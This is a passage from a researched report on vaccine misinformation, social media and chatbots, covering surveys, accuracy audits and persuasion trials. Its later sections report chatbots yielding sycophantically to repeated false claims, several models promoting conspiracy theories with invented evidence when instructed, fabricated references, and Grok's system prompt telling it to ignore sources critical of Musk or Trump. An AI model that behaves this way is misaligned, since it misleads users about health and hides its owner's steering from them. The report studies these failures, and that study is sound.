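Some milder scares are also on record. *Vaccine Hesitancy* recounts how a 1982 American television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, alleged that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough caused brain damage. Yet *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (1998) lists the United States, with Hungary, Poland and East Germany, among the countries that kept coverage high. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in these countries than in eight where anti-vaccine movements had disrupted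 vaccination. American schools required the vaccine, which may explain why a national television scare did much less damage in the United States than in Britain.

In 2015, already in the age of social media, Kenya's Catholic bishops also called for a boycott of a polio vaccine over fears about fertility, but the boycott failed. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio* attributes the different outcome in Nigeria to that country's history, including the Trovan trial and low use of health services.

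A fair comparison would include every vaccine story that reached the national news, before and after social media platforms became common, and measure the average change in vaccination that followed. Nobody appears to have done this. Even if such a study found that earlier scares were just as bad, it would not rule out harm from the platforms, because television audiences, schooling and vaccination laws have changed too.

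### What may be new with platforms

There is good evidence that social media platforms speed up the spread of claims, but little that vaccine refusal spreads faster as a result. *Plandemic* gained millions of views within days, whereas British vaccination coverage fell over about five years. The decline looked slower partly because officials counted vaccinations by a child's second birthday, so a refusal could take more than a year to appear in the figures. The study of the two Fox News hosts found that television could also change behaviour quickly.

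Health scares spread between countries before social media. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* (2003) argues that the scare over the whooping-cough vaccine spread from Britain to other countries, and the eight countries with disrupted vaccination programmes include Japan and Australia. American AIDS denial reached South Africa's president through a local newspaper. Social media has made it easier to spread such claims abroad, so an ordinary user can now do it without being a journalist or an activist with foreign contacts. But no study has measured whether foreign claims now cause more refusal than they used to.

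False claims could also persist without social media. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* reports that researchers expected AIDS denial to fade once effective drugs arrived in the 1990s, but it revived through books and a 15-page article in *Harper's Magazine*. The claim that vaccines cause autism outlived the retraction of Wakefield's paper and influenced the CDC's website in 2025. Social media can keep old posts circulating, as it did with the CDC's first advice on masks, but nobody has measured how much longer this makes a scare last.

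People organised refusal before social media. The Anti-Mask League filled a hall in about a week, and in Victorian Britain the Anti-Vaccination League campaigned until Parliament let parents opt out of compulsory vaccination in 1898, according to *The Anti-vaccination Movement*. Refusal may be easier to organise online, since people can join a group without leaving home or knowing anyone in it. Facebook's anti-vaccine groups rebuilt their connections after the company removed many of the groups. Researchers have counted the members and posts of online groups, but have not shown how many members would have accepted a vaccine if the groups had not existed.

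## What chatbots tell people about vaccines and emergencies

Someone who sees a frightening post about a vaccine can now ask a chatbot whether it is true. Chatbots, or conversational AI, are systems built on large language models that answer users in dialogue, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They had almost no part in the events of 2020 to 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. A chatbot writes a new answer for one person, so usually nobody else is there to object if it is wrong, whereas anyone who sees a false post on social media can reply to it.

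### Who asks chatbots about health

In May 2026, KFF found that 29% of American adults used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. That was close to the share who used social media for this purpose (31%). Daily use of AI hardly changed, rising from 6% to 7%, but the share who never asked a chatbot about health fell from 63% to 41%, so most of the growth came from people who ask now and then.

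Survey estimates of how many people use AI for health depend on how the question is worded. About 60% of adults told KFF in May that they used it for health at least occasionally, but in March only 32% said they had done so in the past year. Some people also read AI-written summaries above their search results without thinking of that as using AI. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, cites OpenAI's own figure that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

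In the March poll, the most common reason for asking was to get a quick answer (KFF, 2026). Many people also wanted to look something up before an appointment, or felt more comfortable asking in private. Nearly one user in five gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason, and about as many said they had no regular doctor. About 42% of those who asked about their physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Not following up would matter for a decision about a child's vaccination, though it may not for a question about a cold.

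### Why frequent users believe more vaccine myths

KFF also asked whether MMR vaccines had been proven to cause autism. The table shows the share who answered "definitely true" or "probably true".

| Where people look for health information | At least weekly | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 37% | 16% |
| AI chatbots | 35% | 20% |

The differences remained after KFF adjusted for age, race, education and party. For chatbots, KFF reported the association only for myths about measles and mRNA vaccines, not for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus.

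In tests, chatbots nearly always rejected well-known vaccine myths, which is hard to reconcile with one possible explanation, that they mislead people about vaccines. Many weekly users may also never ask about vaccines, and an answer about back pain would not make them believe that MMR causes autism. Belief in the autism claim has hardly changed since 2023, but this does not rule out an effect from chatbots, because weekly use of AI for health rose by only seven percentage points between 2024 and 2026. If weekly use made people 15 percentage points more likely to believe the claim, national belief would have risen by about one point, too little for a poll with a three-point margin of error to detect.

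Another explanation is that people who already doubt vaccines turn to chatbots as an alternative to official advice. They may also use social media heavily. KFF does not say whether the association with chatbots remains after adjusting for social media use, so it could be due to what people read on Facebook instead.

Lacking a trusted doctor could also make people more likely both to use chatbots and to believe myths. Among adults without a health care provider they trust, 39% leaned towards believing the autism claim, compared with 24% of those with one, according to KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026). But only 16% of adults lack such a provider, while 20% use chatbots for health every week. Even if everyone without a trusted provider were a weekly user, this would explain about 12 points of the 15-point gap between weekly users and people who never use chatbots.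 If 30% of weekly users and 12% of people who never use chatbots lacked a trusted provider, it would explain about three points. A wider distrust of medicine could explain more, and lacking a trusted doctor may be one sign of it.

Existing doubt seems a more likely explanation than misleading answers, but a single poll cannot show whether the doubt or the chatbot use came first. Researchers would need to measure people's beliefs before and after they start using chatbots.

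### How accurate the answers are

Three studies give a rough idea of how well chatbots answer questions about vaccines. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and experts rated the 250 answers. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines, in English, Spanish and Chinese. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) used 90 multiple-choice questions from a Polish public health website.

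| Test | Models | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5, Grok 2 | February 2025 | 49.6% of answers problematic |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | Newest models from early 2025 | 78–90% correct, depending on the model |
| Siebielec and Raciborski | ChatGPT-5.3, Copilot, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 | March 2026 | 86%, 92%, 97% and 98% correct |

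Tiller's team rated 49.6% of the chatbots' answers problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson towards harm or an ineffective treatment, and 19.6% highly problematic. The widely reported 49.6% is a poor guide to vaccine answers, because the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition (HealthDay, 2026). The team deliberately worded the questions to draw out bad advice, and acknowledges in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that this may have overstated the problem. The models were also old, and the version of ChatGPT dated from November 2022, according to Hedrih (2026) in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*.

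Chen and colleagues found that, on average, the models correctly answered 93% of questions about vaccine misconceptions but only 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three. Another failed to recognise pregnancy as a reason not to give a live vaccine. Of the 150 wrong answers the researchers examined, about half were too general and about a third misapplied a specific rule, such as an age limit or the interval between doses.

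The models' average scores were higher in English (86.0%) than in Spanish (83.7%) or Chinese (80.0%), but the questions differed between languages. When the researchers asked two of the models the same 100 questions in every language, the results were similar.

The Polish test is the best guide to recent models, although developers have released newer ones since the test in March 2026. Copilot ran on a version of the same model as ChatGPT, and the gap between their scores could be due to chance. On one question, about the chickenpox vaccine, all four chatbots made the same kind of error instead of picking the description that the website gave as correct. ChatGPT and Copilot also answered wrongly on whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects. Some of the apparent errors may come from the answer key, which the researchers copied in May 2025, ten months before the test.

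Multiple-choice questions probably overstate how well chatbots do in ordinary use, because the right answer is always among the options, and a worried parent asking a question doesn't supply any options. In Tiller's audit, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came in response to open-ended questions.

Checking an answer can be difficult too. None of the chatbots in that audit gave a fully accurate list of references, and newer models still invent them. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a skin disease, did not exist. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* describes a test of even newer models, in which reviewers found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury.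 They found none in ChatGPT 5.5's 11 answers, and no harmful advice in any of the 44.

### Why an emergency is harder

Researchers established years ago that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and a language model's training text includes many articles explaining this. But three weeks into an epidemic, there may be almost no reliable text about the disease. Official advice can also change after a developer has finished collecting the text. If a model's training text had ended in March 2020 and someone had asked it in mid-April whether healthy people should wear masks, it would probably have repeated the CDC's old advice against them, in the same confident tone as a correct answer.

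Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which helps only if they find accurate, current pages. Just after an agency changes its advice, most pages still give the old version. Anyone who wants to mislead people can also publish pages for a search to find. The Fazze network's articles about a supposed AstraZeneca leak cited one another, and a chatbot that mistook them for independent sources might have presented the leak as confirmed.

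There is some evidence that chatbots can resist planted claims. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard already knew these claims were false, so corrections were probably online by then, and a new rumour would be a harder test. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so they made more errors on subjects they would previously have avoided. The two tests used different questions, so their results can't be used to measure how much chatbots improved in 2026.

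The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of chatbots' answers about current events. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters collected about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, which does not always make an answer false, but 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

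Voting rules, like emergency advice, are official, local and subject to change. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI tools before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been off because the researchers used a programming interface. The researchers said they had found similar results on Claude's website.

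In an epidemic, chatbots would probably do worse than this on comparable questions, because election officials publish most deadlines long in advance, while a health agency may change its advice overnight and leave the old page online. Researchers could test this in the next outbreak by asking each chatbot the same questions every day and recording how long its answers take to reflect each change in advice.

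### When users expect agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user already believes. It probably arises because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, as *Potential Use of AI Chatbots by Patients With Bowel Tumors* suggests, and people like answers that support their views. If someone asks "Why do masks starve you of oxygen?", a sycophantic chatbot would accept the assumption that they do and explain how it happens.

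In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 respond to 11 vaccine myths. They first asked each model whether each myth was true. They then posed as convinced believers, claimed that experts agreed with the myth and asked for supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

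This is encouraging, but 66 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. Reis and colleagues work for Pfizer, but the experts did not know which model had written each answer. The paper dates the test to July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the name of the model is probably wrong. All three models wrote less readable answers for the believer than for the curious sceptic, so the people who most need a correction might be the least likely to understand it.

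Reis and colleagues sent only one message in each conversation, whereas a real believer might argue back. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* describes a University of Arizona study in which researchers repeated 100 false statements to seven older models up to 50 times in one conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted at most four of the statements at first and 18 after 50 repetitions. GPT-4o agreed in under 1% of exchanges. DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement rose from 1% to 22% when the researchers argued instead of repeating themselves.

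The models gave in more often on obscure subjects with little text online. Little has been written about a new disease in its first weeks, so good results on old vaccine myths may not carry over to it. Newer models may give in less often on such subjects, but a test on a familiar myth would not show that.

### Who controls the answer

The US government now runs a chatbot, America.gov, which it says answers only from official sources. It uses Gemini and Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions in the autumn of 2026, as she describes in CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

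It told her to call 911 about chest pain and a numb arm. When she asked about a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, it gave the number for Poison Control first. It also correctly said that raw milk is no healthier than pasteurised milk. On vaccines and autism, it found that the CDC's pages contradicted one another, quoted both versions and said it could not verify a single federal conclusion. This described the government's website accurately but left a settled scientific question open. According to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, CDC officials said that political appointees had made the 2025 change to the autism page without consulting the relevant staff.

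Gounder also asked the chatbot in three ways whether newborns should get a hepatitis B vaccine. Each time it relied on guidance from December 2025 that no longer recommended the vaccine for every newborn. The court ruling that blocked the new childhood schedule had also suspended that change, but the chatbot never mentioned the ruling. Its stated rule was to prefer the agency in charge of a programme and then the most recent official source. That rule would have worked for masks in April 2020, when the CDC's new page was right and the old one wrong, but it failed here because a court had put the older advice back in force.

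Gounder did not count how many of the 37 answers were correct, so her test gives no error rate. It does show how a capable model can give a poor answer because somebody else chose its sources. A ministry that controlled the pages the model had to use could spread a false claim without retraining the model.

A developer can also change a chatbot's answers directly. Most chatbots receive standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In July 2025, Grok told a user that misinformation and disinformation were the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's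 version named low fertility rates instead, according to the New York Times.

Neither change concerned vaccines, but a developer could use the same method to make a chatbot more or less favourable to them, and the public would find it hard to notice. When the CDC rewrote its autism page, anyone could compare the new text with the old. Outsiders could detect a similar change in a chatbot only if they had asked it the same questions before the change and kept the answers.

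## Whether conversation with an AI changes vaccine beliefs

Everyone who sees a post about a vaccine gets the same argument. A correction about blood clots doesn't help a mother who fears that a vaccine will make her daughter infertile. With a chatbot, she can state her own worry, get an answer, ask for the evidence and raise a second objection. Sound answers should therefore change her mind more than a leaflet would, but a chatbot that somebody has set up to mislead her should also do more harm than a post. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on conspiracy theories and politics and rarely on vaccines.

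### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research follows a design that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then had a short conversation with the model, which had instructions to argue against the theory, and rated the statement again. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was much the same two months later. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers.

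*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the test in two new experiments and found slightly smaller effects. Belief fell 14% in the first, from 80.5 to 69.6, and 18% in the second, from 80.5 to 65.9. Among people who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, it moved by only 1.4 points. In the second experiment, only 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, and the rest still thought the theory at least as likely as not.

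In the first experiment, the researchers also changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Model had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Model's replies were about half as long | 13.8 points |
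| Model had instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model used stories and emotional appeals, which had little effect. But the experiment could not detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so warmth or apparent neutrality may still contribute. The last instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

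Across three experiments, each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about two points to the effect, but people with fairly low trust still moved by about 11 points. Costello and his colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

Most of a conversation's effect seems possible without the back-and-forth. A single message that answered the person's stated reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ratio in experiments on political opinions with 76,977 British adults. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models, so the messages had about 71% and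 66% of the effect. Giving a model information about the person, such as their age, party or reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point on average, possibly because people reveal what matters in the conversation anyway.

### When little evidence exists yet

A language model has little counterevidence to draw on when a conspiracy theory is only days old, and the same would be true of a rumour about a new disease. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested dialogues about such theories. They recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the days after two events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

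Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the first event and 7.5 after the second. These drops were a little over half the effect on older theories in *Just the Facts*. Reading a list of the known facts lowered belief by about one point.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts. It more often urged caution while information was scarce, asked people what evidence would support their suspicions, and told them to check credible sources. A chatbot could do the same in a new epidemic, but sending people to credible sources works only if those sources are right, and the CDC was wrong about masks in March 2020.

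The researchers also checked whether the conversations made people less suspicious of later events. Two months later, participants in the Trump conversations were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no significant effect on beliefs about an attack on a church a few weeks later.

### Trials with parents

The best vaccine trials concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, or might not have been. They randomly assigned parents to spend at least three minutes either reading their government's standard material on the vaccine or talking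 with a chatbot, while a control group got no message. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other wrote at most three sentences at a time. Both versions were given the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year, from 0 to 100. The average before the trial was 27. The table shows the gains over the control group in standard deviations. The approximate gains in points assume a standard deviation of 24, slightly below the 25-point spread the researchers report for changes in the answers.

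| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 (about 13 points) | Gain | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (about 12 points) | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 (about 8 points) | Gain | No clear gain |

A leaflet therefore did at least as well as a conversation, and its effect lasted longer. The chatbot with the usual style wrote about 820 words to each parent, and the leaflets were 589 to 680 words long, so parents got a similar amount of information either way. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported having vaccinated their child by day 45. That may have been too soon to see an effect, because parents had to arrange an appointment. The trial was also somewhat smaller than planned.

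Sehgal and his colleagues also describe an American trial in which a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did. Parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

A Chinese trial that checked official vaccination records had a more encouraging result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. Parents of girls in half the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks, while the other parents got only the usual local promotion of the HPV vaccine. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database of information that public health experts had checked, including where to get the vaccine and how to book.

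| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated, according to official records | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Appointment made, according to the parent | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 70.9% | 68.1% |

These percentages leave out the roughly 19% of parents in each group whom the researchers could not follow up. If none of those parents vaccinated or booked an appointment, the rates were 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the other group, which is still a large relative difference. But most of the gain is self-reported appointments, and the researchers do not say how many led to a vaccination.

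The chatbot didn't measurably change parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. About three-quarters were willing at the start, so the chatbot probably helped willing parents act. Reminders may explain part of the gain, because the coordinators sent the chatbot group its link every four days and sent the comparison group nothing. Athey and her colleagues similarly found that advertisements worked best at telling people how to get vaccinated.

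Sehgal and his colleagues cite another Chinese trial, in which a chatbot increased vaccination against pneumococcal disease among older adults. That system was not purely a language model, and it was part of an organised health service. None of these trials shows that talking to a language model led people who opposed a vaccine to get it. HPV vaccination is also less politically divisive than COVID-19 vaccination, so the HPV results may overstate how well chatbots would work in a pandemic.

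### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

A model can argue for a false belief as well as against one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. Each participant whose model argued for the theory later had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims.

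| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, arguments against a false theory changed people's beliefs no more, on average, than arguments for it. But arguments against the theory produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

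Requiring the model to be accurate cut the harm by about two-thirds. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, as the Chicago Tribune's headline about the dead doctor did. A rule against false statements would therefore protect better against the claim that vaccines contain microchips than against a one-sided account of real side effects.

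In a further experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but three of the four had not.

In the laboratory, corrections lowered belief by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, to below its starting level. But the corrections came immediately and from the same kind of system that had misled people, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home might never see one.

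In these conversations, arguments against a theory also made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, but arguments for it had little effect on sharing, even when they changed people's private beliefs. Participants only wrote mock posts, so this is weaker evidence about what they would do on a real platform.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models and eight styles of argument to find out what makes a model persuasive, and used software and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. Additional training could make a small, freely available model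 about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's much larger ones.

The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to emphasise information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling another model to invent information slightly reduced its accuracy but did not make it significantly more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may simply make more mistakes.

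*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders. Ordinary volunteers shifted participants' opinions on British policies by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the models by 12.9. The debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Several hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, did not significantly improve their results.

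The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants had great difficulty recognising false claims, and whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

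These findings fit the experiments on conspiracy theories. People respond to what looks like relevant evidence, and they can't check 30 or 40 claims during a conversation, so the accuracy of those claims depends mostly on whoever builds or instructs the model. A doctor who argues with a patient about a vaccine has the same problem as the debaters, because the patient may bring more claims from a chatbot than the doctor can answer in ten minutes.

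### How long the effects last and who agrees to talk

The effects fade at different rates. The fall in conspiracy belief in the 2024 study lasted two months. In the British political experiments of 2025, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The chatbots' effect on intentions to vaccinate against HPV was undetectable by day 45. This may be because people constantly hear new arguments about politics and vaccines, but seldom think again about conspiracy theories such as those about President Kennedy's assassination.

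A conversation can change what people do if they can act at once. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the chat. A model raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered another chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. Donating took a click, but a parent who wants a vaccine for a child may have to find a clinic, wait weeks and pay.

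Apart from the Chinese trial, nearly all these experiments paid people who had signed up for online surveys. The political conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than many people would choose to spend arguing with a chatbot. Parents in the Chinese trial could use the chatbot whenever they liked, and a typical session lasted about three minutes.

The most distrustful people may refuse to talk at all. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups left the survey before giving their final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who stayed. In *Just the Facts*, even among people who had agreed to take part, those who trusted AI less changed their minds less. A health agency's chatbot would probably have the most trouble reaching people who think the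 agency is lying. Someone spreading doubt would have less trouble reaching this group, because people seem more likely to start a conversation with a source they expect to agree with them.

### Dialogue beside a post and an advertisement

The figures for posts and advertisements in this table come from the earlier estimates by Allen, Athey and their colleagues. The outcomes differ, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

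| Exposure | Outcome | Change soon afterwards | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post with a false claim about COVID-19 vaccines | Intention to get vaccinated | −1.5 points | – |
| Health advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Share of favourable survey answers | +0.55 points | – |
| Government material on HPV | Stated likelihood of vaccinating a child | about +13 points | Small gain at 45 days |
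| Three minutes or more with a chatbot about HPV | Stated likelihood of vaccinating a child | about +8 to +12 points | No clear gain at 45 days |
| Two weeks' access to a chatbot about HPV | Daughter vaccinated or booked | +5.3 points at two weeks | – |
| AI arguing against a conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | about −13 points | Effect lasted two months in the 2024 study |
| AI arguing for a conspiracy theory (GPT-4o) | Belief among people who were unsure | +12 to +14 points | Immediate correction reversed it |
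| AI arguing about British policies | Agreement with a policy | about +13 points | +1.9 points after 5–10 months |

A conversation appears to have many times the effect of a post or an advertisement, but part of the gap comes from how researchers measured them. The advertising figure includes people who scrolled past, while most of the dialogue figures come from people whom researchers paid for their attention. A government leaflet did as well as the chatbot when parents had to spend three minutes on it. A 12-point gain would also leave the average parent in that trial rating their likelihood of vaccinating at only about 39 out of 100.

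The number of people reached can easily outweigh these differences. If a conversation raised the intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by 12 points, about 44 million people would have had to take part to offset the 5.3 million intentions to vaccinate that unflagged links on Facebook may have prevented, and the gain might have faded within weeks. A chatbot that discouraged vaccination equally well would need about the same number of conversations to match the links' effect. The developer of a popular chatbot already has an audience of that size, which a new influence operation would struggle to attract.

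## What the COVID-19 case implies for more capable AI

A chatbot can argue for a vaccine as easily as against one, so persuasive AI could help or hinder the response to the next epidemic. People who cite COVID-19 as a warning about AI expect it to hinder. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A risk institution, such as a public health agency, lowers the harm from a disaster by getting the public to cooperate.
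2. During COVID-19, an information technology, social media, reduced that cooperation.
3. More capable AI shares the features of social media that did so.
4. Therefore AI will weaken the response to future crises.

### How well COVID-19 supports the argument

There is strong evidence that health agencies depend on public cooperation, since the vaccines mainly protected the people who took them.

The evidence that social media reduced cooperation is moderate for vaccination and weak for everything else. One estimate is that Facebook links prevented up to 3 million vaccinations. That loss would account for less than 2% of American COVID-19 deaths from February 2021 to the end of 2022, and the estimate excludes any good that favourable posts did. Platforms may have done more harm by slowly lowering trust or by rewarding divisive politicians, but nobody has measured either effect well.

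COVID-19 provides almost no direct evidence on whether AI shares the harmful features of social media, because chatbots played almost no part in the pandemic. The answer depends on which features did the damage. If the problem was that anyone could easily publish to a huge audience, AI makes publishing even easier. If it was software that ranked posts by engagement, a chatbot that answers questions works differently, although AI-written posts would still pass through the same feeds. If it was a president with 80 million followers, AI adds little to the problem.

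Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because AI could share the harmful features of social media and also have helpful ones that outweigh them. The argument also needs the premise that the harmful features will outweigh the helpful ones, and data from 2020 to 2022 cannot show that.

### Degraded information as a risk factor

Some researchers worry about crisis information even though it kills nobody directly. The philosopher Toby Ord gave them a useful concept in his book *The Precipice* (2020), which is about existential catastrophes, meaning those that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the total risk without being such a catastrophe itself. In simplified form, he measures it like this:

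*contribution of a factor = total risk now − total risk if the factor were as low as possible*

Ord borrowed the approach from research on global health, where smoking adds to deaths from cancer, heart disease and other causes without being a disease itself. His main example is war between great powers. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thought eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points.

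Degraded crisis information could be a risk factor in the same sense, but only for disasters in which the public's response matters. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance this century of a catastrophic pandemic and an 8% chance of catastrophes in which public cooperation makes little difference, for a total risk of about 10%. If worse information raised the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 2% to 3%, the total would rise to about 11%.

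By Ord's measure, the online content that researchers have studied made a small contribution to American COVID-19 deaths. Its contribution could be much larger in another disaster. A five-percentage-point drop in vaccination can cause measles outbreaks but might matter little for a disease that stops spreading at 70% immunity.

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem under the name "epistemic security", which it defines as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The threats it describes include competition for attention, which rewards striking claims over true ones; closed communities that reject unwelcome information; and technologies that make it harder to judge a source. One of the researchers later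 wrote in *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022) that degraded information could stop people from saving the world even if it was clear how.

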